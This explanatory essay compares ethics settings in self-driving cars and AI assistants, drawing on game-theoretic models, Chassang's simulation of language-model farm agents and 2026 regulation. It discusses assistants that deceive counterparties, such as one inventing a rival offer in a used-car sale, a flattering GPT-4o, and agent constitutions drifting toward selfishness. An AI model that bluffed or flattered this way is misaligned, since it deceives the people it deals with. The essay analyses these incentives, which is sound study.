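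The American approach depends on having a driver to blame. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petitioner's claim that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists about 1,000 vehicles and no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate further. Tesla decides how fast its self-driving cars go, so the agency can't hold a human driver responsible.

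### Whether a speed profile is an ethics setting

A speed profile is in effect an ethics setting, because a faster one can save the owner time at other people's risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faster profile saves the owner two minutes on a journey, which she values at 30p, but adds 5 in 100 million to her own risk of death and 20 in 100 million to other people's. At £2 for each one-in-a-million risk, as in the earlier example, the added risk costs her 10p and everyone else 40p. Her net gain is 20p, so an agent that multiplied others' losses by α would choose the faster profile only if α were below 0.5.

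On an empty motorway the faster profile might add only 2 in 100 million to other people's risk, which costs them 4p. It is then right for any α below 5, so even an impartial car would use it. A profile therefore fixes a manner of driving, and the weight this gives to other people depends on who is nearby.

A profile also offers the owner a different benefit from the knob. Survey respondents wanted a car that would protect them, whereas Mad Max saves them time but makes them less safe. A buyer worried about her own survival would be better off choosing Sloth, which is also better for pedestrians. Tesla's case is therefore good evidence that a maker will sell its customers an advantage at other people's expense, but weak evidence that makers will compete to protect passengers in crashes.

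It also doesn't show the last step, in which rivals follow. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had made its cars drive more assertively. This is weak evidence of a rival following, because Waymo attributed the change to the demands of busy streets and its passengers don't choose a profile. Tesla's own moves seem more like one company testing how far it can go. It retreated in 2018 after public criticism, in 2022 after a recall and in 2026 under European pressure, and it went further where nobody stopped it.

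### Assistants

The best-known argument that competition rewards selfishness in AI systems generally is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. He argues that natural selection works wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread, and AI systems meet all three conditions. Developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones, and drop those that don't sell. The point that matters for defaults, as Ao and Wu summarise it, is that a system with more discretion can behave responsibly when that is useful and still take profitable actions that a constrained system must refuse.

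In the used-car example, the assistant that invented a rival offer made its owner £160 more on average. If sellers compared results, they would gradually switch to assistants that bluff, and a maker that forbade bluffing would lose customers. But prices vary by more than £160 anyway, so someone selling one car could hardly detect the difference, while a firm selling a thousand cars a month easily could. Selection of the kind Hendrycks describes should therefore work faster on assistants for businesses than on those for households, although businesses also have more to lose from a fraud claim.

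Some evidence suggests that customers could choose an AI assistant by how good a deal it gets them. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain with each other as buyers and sellers, and some models got significantly better deals for their users than others. However, the study measured bargaining skill, and an assistant can bargain well without lying. A maker that advertised better deals might be selling a more skilful assistant or a more dishonest one.

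Makers do advertise loyalty. When Amazon objected to Perplexity's shopping agent in November 2025, Perplexity answered in a post called *Bullying is Not Innovation* that such an agent works for the user, not for Perplexity or Amazon. That promise puts the user ahead of Amazon, which wants to show her advertisements, and protects her from the paid steering that Fossa warned about. A small seller might still worry about an agent that works only for the buyer, but Perplexity wasn't offering to deceive anyone.

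The clearest case of a default drifting towards the user is the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days, after users complained and mocked it. Those users could see the fault in their own conversations, but a buyer who overpays because of an invented bidder doesn't know that she has anything to complain about. Concern for reputation will therefore restrain that sort of default much less. The makers' published rules forbid some such acts, but competition could lead a maker to revise its rules.

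A race between makers to ship selfish assistants or selfish crash settings is still a prediction. The prediction also depends on the assumption that a constraint can only disadvantage the owner. Ao and Wu dispute this, because people may deal more generously with an assistant they know cannot cheat them.

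## What changes when others can see the setting

A constraint on an assistant can benefit its user if the other side knows about it. Suppose one in three used cars of a certain model has a worn gearbox, which costs the buyer £1,500, and she can't tell which cars have one. She will take about £500 off her offer for any of them. A seller with a sound car can win back that £500 if she knows his assistant discloses every fault, so he may want the honest setting even if he cares nothing about her. A seller with a worn gearbox won't want it, but buyers would soon become suspicious of anyone who turned it down.

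Economists call this strategic delegation, which means choosing an agent whose aims differ from your own because of how other people will respond to it. It requires that the other party can see the setting and rely on it before acting. In the car sale, visibility favours the considerate setting, but in some markets it gives owners a reason to choose agents more ruthless than they are.

### Two sellers and their agents

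Two roasters sell the same coffee. A kilo costs each of them £10, nobody will pay more than £40, and every kilo either roaster sells lowers the price by £1. Each has an agent that decides how much to sell. If each agent maximises only its owner's profit, each sells 10 kilos at £20 and earns its owner £100.

One roaster now sets her agent to value each kilo sold at £7.50 more than the profit on it, so it aims to sell more. The rival's agent can see this, predicts a low price, and cuts back. The agents sell 15 and 7.5 kilos at £17.50 a kilo, giving the first roaster a profit of £112.50 and the second £56.25. The first roaster doesn't value volume for its own sake, but she gains part of her rival's market by using an agent that does.

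The rival does best by also using an aggressive agent. If both roasters reason like this, they each settle on a bonus of £6 a kilo, sell 12 kilos at £16 a kilo and make a profit of £72. If only one of them went back to a plain agent, that roaster's profit would fall to £64.

The example follows two models from the 1980s. In John Vickers's 1985 model, owners reward managers for profit plus quantity sold. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2011) adopts this version. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987), owners reward managers for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. Both models produce the same prices and profits.

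The coffee drinkers gain £88 from this, because they get 24 kilos instead of 20 and pay £4 less for each kilo. The roasters together lose £56. So, unlike the race to selfish crash settings, this race to be aggressive doesn't leave everyone worse off.

If the roasters could set only α, the weight their agents give to the other roaster's profit, both would go further than selfishness and choose a negative number, about −1/3. At that setting, an agent counts every pound the rival loses as a gain of 33p. Each roaster would then earn about £84. A floor at α = 0 would bring them back to £100 each and raise the price from £17.50 to £20. A floor for assistants normally protects the other party to a deal, but this one would protect two competitors from each other at their customers' expense.

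The £7.50 bonus works only if the rival knows about it. If he doesn't, his agent goes on selling 10 kilos, the aggressive agent sells 13.75, and its owner earns about £86 instead of £100. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos cite a 1991 proof by Michael Katz that delegation has no value when rivals can't observe it. Fershtman and Judd therefore expect each owner to want rivals to know how she pays her manager.

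They also found that the result reverses when sellers compete on price with somewhat different products. A seller who raises her price can then expect her rival to raise his, so owners want visibly mild agents. Both sellers earn more, and buyers pay higher prices. Two sales assistants with considerate settings towards each other would behave rather like a cartel. In general, an aggressive agent benefits its owner when rivals respond by retreating, and a mild one does so when rivals become milder too.

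Some conditions weaken the effect:

- With many sellers, each owner's best setting approaches plain profit-seeking, because one agent's aggression barely affects the others.
- If the agents commit to quantities one after another, only the first seller keeps a plain agent. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos show that the last has the most aggressive agent and earns the most, because the earlier ones make room for it in advance.
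- An agent with orders to sell exactly 10 kilos whatever happens gives its rival nothing to push against. Fershtman and Judd point out that two such agents would keep the sellers at their original profits, but that an owner who is unsure about demand wants an agent that can adapt.

Merging traffic resembles the coffee market, except that there are no customers who benefit. A driver who knows that the car beside her never gives way will probably brake, so a visible Mad Max setting could save its owner time. If every car had one, nobody would brake and more cars would collide. Other drivers can cut in front of a visibly altruistic car with little risk. Crisp's doubt about people who step out on purpose to make a car swerve also concerns visible altruism.

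### Assistants that can only cooperate

Visibility can also help people out of a prisoner's dilemma. In the model by Ao and Wu, owners are paired at random and play the dilemma once through their assistants. The illustration uses the same payoffs as the freelancer example in the first section. Each owner gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that owner gets 0 and the other gets 5. Selfish owners care only about these payoffs. The others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra 3 in satisfaction when both sides cooperate, so mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them and cheating a cooperative partner only 5. Owners can't tell which kind of owner they have met.

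When settings are hidden, a conditional cooperator has to guess whether the other side will cooperate. If the probability of that is q, cooperating is worth 6q to her and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), so cooperating is at least as good only if q is a half or more. Selfish owners always defect, so conditional cooperators must make up at least half the population before they can cooperate. If they make up only 40 per cent, everybody defects and earns 1, including the conditional cooperators, who would have preferred to cooperate.

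Now let each owner choose between two assistants and let the other side see the choice. One can only cooperate, and Ao and Wu call it "moral AI". The other leaves its owner free to do either. A conditional cooperator with a free assistant who meets a committed one knows that it will cooperate, so she cooperates too. Committing therefore turns a meeting with such a person from mutual defection, worth 1, into mutual cooperation, worth 6. In a meeting with a selfish owner, committing turns a payoff of 1 into 0. If conditional cooperators are a share c of the population and nobody has committed yet, committing pays when

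5c > 1 − c, or c > 1/6.

So visible commitment lowers the share of conditional cooperators needed for cooperation from a half to a sixth. It works even though nobody learns anything about anyone's character, because the other side only has to know what the assistant can do.

Not every conditional cooperator commits, because one who keeps a free assistant can still cooperate with committed partners, who cooperate in return, and selfish owners can't exploit her. At c = 0.4, 70 per cent of conditional cooperators commit, the share at which the two kinds of assistant are equally attractive to them.

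### Why the selfish gain most

Selfish owners always choose the free assistant. Whenever they meet a committed assistant, they defect and earn 5, instead of the 1 they would have earned without these assistants. The table, calculated from the model, shows each group's average earnings and leaves out the satisfaction of cooperating.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Owners with committed assistants | Average earnings of conditional cooperators | Average earnings of selfish owners |
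|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 16% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Everybody earned 1 before. At 40 per cent everybody is better off than that, but the selfish gain far more. At 20 per cent the conditional cooperators earn slightly less than they would if nobody had committed, but they still choose to commit because they value cooperation itself.

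Ao and Wu then assume that the type of person who earns more becomes more common over time. Selfish owners earn more in every row but the last, so conditional cooperators become rarer and the population moves down the table. Once conditional cooperators fall to a sixth of the population, nobody commits any longer, everybody defects, and the decline stops. Without these assistants, a population that started with 40 per cent conditional cooperators would have stayed there, because everyone would have earned the same. Ao and Wu call moral AI "self-liquidating" because it wears away the preferences that created demand for it. Hendrycks also expected constrained AI to lose out, but because constraints are a handicap, whereas in Ao and Wu's model the constraint makes the assistant attractive.

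The first half of this argument is much stronger than the second. As soon as anyone visibly promises to cooperate with everyone, selfish owners can exploit that promise. But the decline happens only if people take on whichever character earns more. That may happen over generations, through upbringing or imitation, though few people would become selfish because a neighbour's assistant gets better deals. The last row of the table is therefore a weak forecast for the next ten years of assistants.

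Some other models give a more encouraging result. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* cites work in which a small fraction of agents that always cooperate is enough to stabilise cooperation in a whole population, and an experiment in which such partners had the same effect on more self-interested people. The results probably differ because in many of those models the cooperative agents are a fixed part of the population and stay however badly others treat them, whereas Ao and Wu's committed assistants have owners who bear the losses and can stop using them.

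### Poor visibility, leaks and refusal

Ao and Wu relax three assumptions one at a time.

If each side sees the other's assistant only with probability ρ, committing is less useful, because an unseen promise changes nobody's behaviour and still leaves the person who made it open to exploitation. With the payoffs above, the threshold rises from 1/6 to 1/(6ρ), as long as ρ is greater than a third. If ρ is one half, conditional cooperators must make up a third of the population before any of them commits. Cooperation is harder to start, but the decline ends sooner and leaves more conditional cooperators.

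A leaky constraint has the opposite effect. Suppose the committed assistant's safeguards fail one time in five, letting its owner defect if she wants to. Other people know about the leak but can't see when it happens. An 80 per cent chance of cooperation is still enough for a conditional cooperator to cooperate, so the commitment keeps its main benefit. Its owner can also sometimes protect herself against selfish partners. The threshold falls from 1/6 to 1/7, and the decline goes further before it stops. The result holds only for small leaks, which with these payoffs means a failure rate below one in three.

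The right to refuse a partner matters most for assistants, because the other party to a deal can usually walk away. In one stable outcome, every owner uses a committed assistant and refuses to deal with free ones. All owners earn 3, including selfish owners, who choose a committed assistant because nobody would deal with them otherwise. Selfish owners then have no advantage, so the decline never begins.

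But another outcome is also stable if walking away is worth 0.5 to each side and only a tenth of owners are conditional cooperators. In that outcome, the conditional cooperators all commit and refuse free assistants, while the selfish owners deal with one another. The conditional cooperators find a willing partner one time in ten and average 0.75, and the selfish owners average 0.95. Refusal protects considerate owners much better once most people refuse, but the model doesn't show how a population would reach that point.

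Pedestrians can't use this remedy, because nobody can refuse to be in a crash. A pedestrian might keep away from cars whose selfish settings she could see, but she can hardly choose which cars pass her.

### Farms that refuse to trade

*Interactive Alignment*, by the Princeton economist Chassang (2026), tests whether refusal protects considerate agents in practice, using language-model agents that run farms. Each farm grows either barley or hops and has to trade with a farm of the other kind to make beer. The agent then decides how much of the beer to give to humans, who produce nothing, and how much to invest in winning new farms. Every farm has a "constitution", a short list of written principles that its trading partner can read before agreeing to trade. The experiment has no owners, and the humans are the outsiders, so the constitution acts as a setting for how much outsiders count.

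Each run has 100 farms and lasts 100 rounds. In every round 40 farms close, and the new ones go mostly to the agents that invested most and inherit those agents' constitutions. After each round, each farm has a one in four chance of having a randomly chosen principle rewritten based only on that round's results, and every agent then revises its whole list of principles. An agent that gives away half its beer therefore grows more slowly than one that keeps everything, and its generous rule can also be lost in rewriting.

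Chassang started all the farms in a run with the same constitution, tried four constitutions, and ran each ten times:

1. The altruist gives humans at least half the beer and trades with anyone.
2. The enforcer does the same but refuses partners who don't commit to giving at least 40 per cent.
3. The norm enforcer also refuses partners who aren't selective about their own partners.
4. The pragmatic norm enforcer has similar rules but adapts them. It gives 30 per cent instead of half when its partner makes no commitment to humans. If humans received less than 40 per cent of all beer in the previous round, it only asks that its partner give something.

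| Starting constitution | Share of beer going to humans | Units of beer for humans | Trades that went through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Selfish variants quickly displaced the altruists. Refusing to trade with the selfish variants slowed this but didn't stop it. In the last 20 rounds, humans received about 6 per cent of the beer whichever of the first three constitutions the farms had started with. The pragmatic farms gave more than the others throughout, but their share was also falling.

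The norm enforcers also produced about a quarter less beer than the altruists because their refusals made so many trades fail, and humans got hardly more from them than from the simpler enforcers. Chassang found that agents were still turning down a good share of trades at the end, when most of the generosity had gone and refusing no longer served its purpose.

The paper's mathematical section explains both the unravelling and the collapse. Suppose every farm gives beer to humans and refuses partners who don't. A farm that drops the second rule loses nothing, because nobody checks for it. Once enough farms have dropped it, a farm can safely keep all its beer. A rule that also requires partners to have the same rule prevents this, because any farm that weakens it is excluded.

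But it can fail once selfish farms gain a foothold. Let u be the share of selfish farms and suppose that norm enforcers give away half their beer. Enforcers trade only with each other, so one of them finds a partner with probability 1 − u and invests half the result. A selfish farm can trade only with other selfish farms, which happens with probability u, but it invests everything. The selfish farms grow faster when

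u > (1 − u)/2, or u > 1/3.

If a run of bad luck makes a third of the farms selfish, the rest therefore become selfish too. The pragmatic rule is meant to prevent this. In the theoretical version, its followers stop giving and stop refusing trade when they are in the minority, so they survive and can start again later. In the experiment, they never stop giving altogether, because drifting constitutions tended to keep some generosity for a while.

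The pragmatic rule's top ranking seems fairly solid, since it also came first with a different language model, Qwen3-8B, and humans again received a falling share. The order of the two simpler enforcers is less certain, because the plain enforcers gave humans more than the norm enforcers did in a single run with an older OpenAI model and a slightly different way of rewriting principles. The experiment also doesn't show how fast any of this would happen, because Chassang chose very high rates of closure and rewriting to keep the cost of the simulations down.

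Unlike these farms, owners of household assistants can restore a rule that has drifted. Firms whose agents revise their own instructions look more like the farms, especially if the most profitable instructions spread from one agent to the next. The mechanism also needs many independent traders. Chassang notes that it can't work if production becomes concentrated, because a dominant seller can ignore refusals.

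### What one agent can learn about another

An assistant that meets another assistant today can learn who made it but little about how it will behave. Ao and Wu give the example of the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard for communication between agents, which requires each agent to provide an "Agent Card" listing details such as its identity, provider, version, capabilities and security requirements. They point out that the card doesn't certify any limits on the agent's behaviour.

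Suppose the assistant selling the car with the worn gearbox shows the buyer its card. If the card is accurate, she can look up the maker's published rules and learn something about the floor, though even the floor is uncertain because researchers have found gaps between makers' rules and their models' conduct. She still doesn't know what the seller typed, since the card would be the same for "Mention every fault" and "get me as much as you can". Ao and Wu cite research showing that a model's writing style can reveal which model it is, but the style doesn't reveal the owner's instructions either.

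A card could say that the assistant is honest with buyers. Sellers who intend to cheat would be the first to add this claim, since they gain most when buyers trust them. In Ao and Wu's model, a selfish owner can't fake commitment because a committed assistant is unable to defect. But anyone can put the claim on a card without constraining the assistant.

Economists know this problem from managers' pay. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos mention the argument that regulators make many listed companies publish what their managers earn, so that rivals can see the incentives. Katz doubted that this achieves much, because the announcements give the amounts paid but not the rules that produce them. An assistant's record of past deals has a similar limitation, because it shows what the assistant did under earlier instructions, which the owner may have changed since.

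Reading an agent's instructions directly would be better. The farms in Chassang's simulation can do this, but he doubts it would be enough outside a simulation, because it is hard to check that an agent applies its constitution to every important decision, and doing so might require companies to reveal trade secrets. He suggests that agents could instead judge each other by their observed choices.

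Even accurate information helps only if people look at it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report a result by Felix Vardy about games where one player commits first and the other must spend time or money to see the commitment. Committing has no value in such a game, however little time or money looking takes. If buyers are confident that sellers' assistants are honest, none of them will spend even a minute checking, and then a seller loses nothing by choosing a dishonest one. Kyle Bagwell showed that a noisy view of the first move can have the same effect. Fershtman and Ehud Kalai later found that delegation can keep its value if there is some chance that the other side observes the contract accurately. An assistant that checked every counterpart automatically would also make looking almost effortless, but Vardy's result would still apply if looking took any time or money at all.

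The most ambitious idea is program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code and cooperates only if the other program is suitable. Two strangers could then cooperate in a single meeting without the risk of being cheated, because each program would defect against an agent that lacked a suitable program. This would suit short programs with fixed rules better than today's assistants. An assistant's behaviour depends on a huge trained model as well as on what its owner tells it, so the other side couldn't predict what it will do even after reading all of it.

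## Ways to limit the choice, compared

Because pedestrians can't refuse to deal with a selfish car, most proposals for cars restrict the owner's choice directly. Governments could remove the selfish setting, make owners take extra steps to select it, or charge for it.

### One harm-minimising setting for everyone

A mandatory harm-minimising setting ends the dilemma that Gogoll and Müller described, because no owner can gain by switching to a selfish one. But an owner who dislikes the setting can still drive herself, which creates the utility paradox. The 2016 article by Bonnefon and colleagues, reprinted in part in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, estimates that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90 per cent of traffic accidents, so a rule that puts buyers off could lead to many avoidable deaths.

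A calculation with invented numbers shows when this drawback outweighs the benefit. Suppose human driving causes H = 100 deaths per unit of travel and automated driving causes A = 10. The automated share of travel is u₁ = 60 per cent if owners may choose their settings and u₂ = 50 per cent under a mandate. Selfish settings add d deaths per unit of automated travel.

- With free choice, there are 0.6 × (10 + d) + 0.4 × 100 = 46 + 0.6d deaths.
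- Under the mandate, there are 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 deaths.

The mandate therefore saves lives only if d is above 15. In general, it saves lives when

u₁ × d > (u₁ − u₂) × (H − A).

The left side is the number of deaths that selfish settings cause, and the right side is the number that the mandate causes by keeping people in human-driven cars.

With these numbers, selfish settings would have to raise deaths from automated driving from 10 to 25 for the mandate to prevent as many deaths as it causes. When a car must choose between its one occupant and three other people, a selfish setting causes two more deaths than a harm-minimising one. So even if every owner were selfish, three-quarters of the original 10 deaths would have to come from such crashes. That seems unlikely, so the mandate would probably increase deaths.

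The result depends heavily on how many people the mandate puts off. If uptake falls only to 59 per cent, the break-even value of d drops from 15 to 1.5, and if uptake doesn't fall at all, the mandate is better whenever selfish settings cause any extra deaths. The British survey answers are less favourable to a mandate. They put uptake at 77 per cent under free choice and 47 per cent under a mandate, so d would have to exceed 35 for the mandate to be better. But the 47 per cent was for a rule protecting occupants, and what people say about a car they have never seen is a poor guide to what they will buy.

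Takaguchi and colleagues suggest letting owners choose at first and imposing a harm-minimising setting once self-driving cars have largely replaced human-driven ones. By then nobody would go back to driving, so the right side of the inequality would be close to zero. The drawback is that owners would have a free choice in the early years, when most of the people in front of their cars own no such car and gain least from a selfish setting, although they do gain from having fewer human drivers around. A government might also find it hard to take away a choice that owners had grown used to.

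Harm-minimising software also needs an accurate count of the people it might hit. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that current systems can't always provide one, and that children are harder to detect because they are small. A car that followed the rule perfectly could still hit the larger group because it had failed to detect someone.

A general duty of impartiality for assistants would be a mistake, because owners would haggle for themselves or use an assistant from a maker the law can't reach. A narrower mandate could work for shared resources. For example, the residents of a building could require every household's assistant to pay that household's share of the charger's upkeep, without regulating how the assistant treats anyone else.

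### No setting that ranks lives

Bracanović thinks cars should have no rule for choosing one life over another. He argues on Kantian grounds that personal and mandatory settings both treat somebody merely as a means, which is wrong unless that person agrees or would agree if asked. Someone who orders a pizza uses the delivery driver to get dinner, but the driver agrees to this in exchange for a wage. A plane-crash survivor who kills a sleeping fellow survivor to eat him has no such consent. Bracanović sees a car that runs someone over to protect its passenger in the same way, whether the owner or the state made the rule.

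The comparison with eating a fellow survivor fits a car that steers into a pedestrian because hitting her will stop it before it reaches a lorry. It fits the tunnel case less well, because the passenger doesn't need the child for anything and would be better off if the road were empty. Driving on may still be wrong, but not for the same reason. A consent test would also count against a car that merely braked, since a pedestrian it hit wouldn't have consented either.

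Bracanović's utilitarian argument reuses the point about fear that he applied to the survival lottery. He expects a mandatory setting to frighten more people than a hospital that killed visitors for their organs, because almost everybody uses the roads. He doesn't claim to have shown that people would react this way, and he concedes that a mandatory setting would keep traffic deaths lowest. He prefers cars without a setting because they would lead to the second-fewest deaths and, in his view, do far less moral damage. He notes that societies already reject some ways of saving lives, such as torturing kidnappers.

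Buyers' reluctance may give him a better argument than their fear. Suppose a car that only brakes and stays in its lane kept uptake at 60 per cent but caused 3 more deaths per unit of travel than a harm-minimising one. The total would be 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 100 = 47.8 deaths, compared with 55 under the mandate. Some evidence suggests that the public would accept such a car. In one study, participants could choose to treat both groups in a crash equally instead of saving the larger one. Hölzer reads the data as showing that 81.6 per cent did so, and thinks a recent book on crash dilemmas reversed the figures. Takaguchi and colleagues put the share at about 40 per cent, so it is uncertain but not small.

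The main objection, from Rahwan, is that a car without an ethics setting still distributes risk through everyday choices such as lane position. Bracanović himself quotes an example from a 2019 article by Bonnefon and colleagues, in which two companies sell cars that prevent 80 per cent of deaths. Out of 100 original deaths, one company's cars would leave 10 passengers and 10 pedestrians dead, and the other's 2 passengers and 18 pedestrians. This difference could arise without any code about whose life matters more.

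Hölzer argues that cars should brake rather than swerve by default, but warns that a system with fewer crashes overall may move risk from occupants to pedestrians and cyclists. In the tunnel case, a brake-only car kills the child even if swerving would have put the passenger at only a 10 per cent risk, just as a very selfish car would. But the rule is predictable, so people on the pavement know that no car will deliberately swerve into them.

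Even if a car has no selfish setting, buyers can still pick the brand that protects them best. Limiting the settings therefore works only if regulators also check how each model divides risk in ordinary driving.

An assistant must have a setting in this sense, since it has to favour its owner to some degree whenever it bargains. But a ban on ranking people by personal characteristics would work well for assistants. An assistant selling a car shouldn't quote a higher price because of the buyer's ethnicity, even if its owner tells it to.

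### A mandated default with limited control

Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, defends a compromise in which the law requires certain defaults and owners keep limited control. He draws on research into choice architecture, or how the presentation of options affects what people choose.

A default works on people who never open the menu, but it doesn't change what an owner gains from a selfish setting. On the savings-plan figures used earlier, a harm-minimising default would prevent about as many deaths as a selfish one would add (44 a year), though the real effect could be much smaller. A legal default would also stop makers from competing by shipping a more selfish one.

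The limits affect owners who open the menu. Suppose the law lets them go up to x = 2/3, which added no deaths in the earlier model with three lives against one. A car set to this limit behaves differently from a harm-minimising one only when going straight would cause between one and two times as many expected deaths as swerving. If swerving gave the passenger a 40 per cent risk of death and going straight gave a pedestrian a 60 per cent risk, the car would go straight, adding 0.2 expected deaths.

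This compromise could do better than either extreme. Suppose free choice adds 5 deaths per unit of automated travel and Formosa's arrangement adds only 1. In the earlier calculation, free choice leads to 49 deaths, and the compromise leads to fewer if uptake stays above about 57 per cent. The compromise could keep almost 3 per cent of all travel from being automated and still save lives compared with free choice.

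Someone has to decide where the limit goes, and any limit above x = 0.5 allows some extra deaths. A maker could address Millar's objection about consent by explaining the default when it hands over the car. The law should also set how long a change lasts. A parent might choose more protection for a trip with a child and forget to change it back, so the setting should return to the default when the car next starts.

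AI assistants already work in a similar way, except that their makers set both the defaults and the minimum standard. A law could fix the few defaults that matter most to outsiders, such as disclosing a known fault to a buyer, and leave the rest to the makers.

### Charging for a selfish setting

Contissa and colleagues suggest that owners who choose a selfish setting should pay higher insurance premiums or get less cover, because the setting makes other people more likely to be hurt. Higher premiums are better, because with less cover a victim's family might have to claim from an owner who couldn't pay.

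In the earlier model, a selfish setting lowers an owner's risk of death by 1 in a million a year and raises everyone else's combined risk by 3 in a million. A charge for the selfish setting will change her choice only if it exceeds the value she puts on her lower risk. If she values it at £2 a year, any charge above that is enough.

An insurer might not charge that much. It would want to cover the extra claims, and 3 in a million times the compensation for a death comes to more than £2 only if the compensation is above about £670,000. Payments can be far lower, especially when the victim had no dependants. A government could instead add a tax of £6 a year. The owner would then pay for the risk she imposes at the rate at which she values her own safety, and she would keep the selfish setting only if avoiding a 1 in a million risk was worth more than £6 to her.

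Actual buyers may care much more than this about the crash programme. Takaguchi and colleagues think a subsidy of about £4,000 might move Japanese buyers to cars that save the most lives, which works out at £400 a year over ten years. If people who want a selfish setting feel as strongly, a tax of a few pounds would hardly affect them.

Charges also let rich owners buy a setting that endangers others. Some owners might feel less guilty about a selfish setting once they had paid for it. The insurer would also have to know the setting, so the car must report it or store it where the insurer can check.

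Charges suit assistants better when they apply to what the assistant does. In the example with ten households, booking a spare charging slot gave one household a gain of 1 and the others a combined loss of 1.8. A fee of 1.8 would stop nearly all such bookings, but a household that really needed the slot could still pay for it. A restaurant can similarly charge a deposit for each table. Nobody has to inspect the assistant's instructions, because the restaurant can see that a table is empty. Charges don't work for lies, because the person who could charge for a lie doesn't know about it.

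### Disclosure and the right to refuse

If assistants had to disclose their settings and people could refuse to deal with selfish ones, owners of selfish assistants would lose some deals. Suppose the payoffs are those in the freelancer example and a refused owner gets 0.5. Everyone else has a considerate assistant, and a share r of them refuse selfish ones. A selfish owner then averages 5(1 − r) + 0.5r, while a considerate owner gets 3. The selfish setting is worse for its owner when r is above 4/9, or about 44 per cent. Below that, selfish owners still do better, and the people who refuse them lose by turning down deals.

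Disclosure also needs a reliable way to check an assistant's instructions, which agents' cards don't provide. Refusing has drawbacks too, as Chassang's farm simulations showed.

A right to refuse cars with selfish settings would not help pedestrians directly, because they cannot use it themselves. A passenger can decline to get into a taxi, but she has little reason to, since a selfish setting protects her. A city could refuse on pedestrians' behalf by licensing only taxi fleets with acceptable settings, but that amounts to a mandate within the city. Disclosing settings to regulators and insurers would still help them enforce the other remedies.

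### Rules adopted by late 2026

The European Commission's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles come closest to limiting ethics settings directly. They ban putting occupants first and, when a risk to human life is unavoidable, forbid the system to weigh people by personal characteristics. A model must meet the rules before it is approved, so an owner can't opt out of them. Much like Germany's rules, they ban selfish settings without requiring the car to minimise deaths, though it must take account of how vulnerable other road users are. In March 2026 the Commission extended the rules to more kinds of vehicle.

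The same rules include a small disclosure duty. If a car can also be driven manually, traffic officers must be able to recognise whether it is driving itself. The duty doesn't cover the car's priorities, and it doesn't require the car to inform pedestrians.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which it expects to take effect in January 2027. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that makers must show that their system "poses no unreasonable risk", have their safety processes audited and keep monitoring the cars. It mentions no rule about weighing passengers against other people. If the rules leave this trade-off to makers, a car that quietly favours its passengers could reach many countries after a single approval, because countries in one of the two agreements involved accept each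 other's approvals.

The global rules exclude driver-assistance systems, so they don't cover Tesla's speed profiles. In November the Dutch authority approved terms for Tesla that resemble Formosa's compromise. The speed margin is capped at 10 per cent and returns to zero each time the car starts. These terms concern speed rather than crashes, but speed is where owners of today's cars have a real choice.

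| Remedy | Effect on the owner's incentive | Main cost | Suits | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harm-minimising setting | Removes the selfish option, but some owners keep driving themselves | Lives lost if uptake falls | Cars, once few people would go back to driving | EU ban on putting occupants first |
| No setting that ranks lives | Removes the option, but buyers can choose a more protective brand | Hidden trade-offs and some extra deaths | Cars; for assistants, only a ban on ranking by personal characteristics | EU and German bans on weighing personal characteristics |
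| Mandated default with limited control | Makes selfishness less rewarding and takes some effort to select | Some extra deaths, and a limit that is hard to set | Both | Dutch terms for Tesla's speed margin |
| Charges | Makes selfishness cost more than it is worth | Rich owners can pay, and small charges may not deter | Assistants, for acts that others can see | Restaurant deposits |
| Disclosure and refusal | Costs selfish owners deals if enough people refuse | Checking, and lost deals | Assistants | Agent cards, which don't show the owner's instructions |
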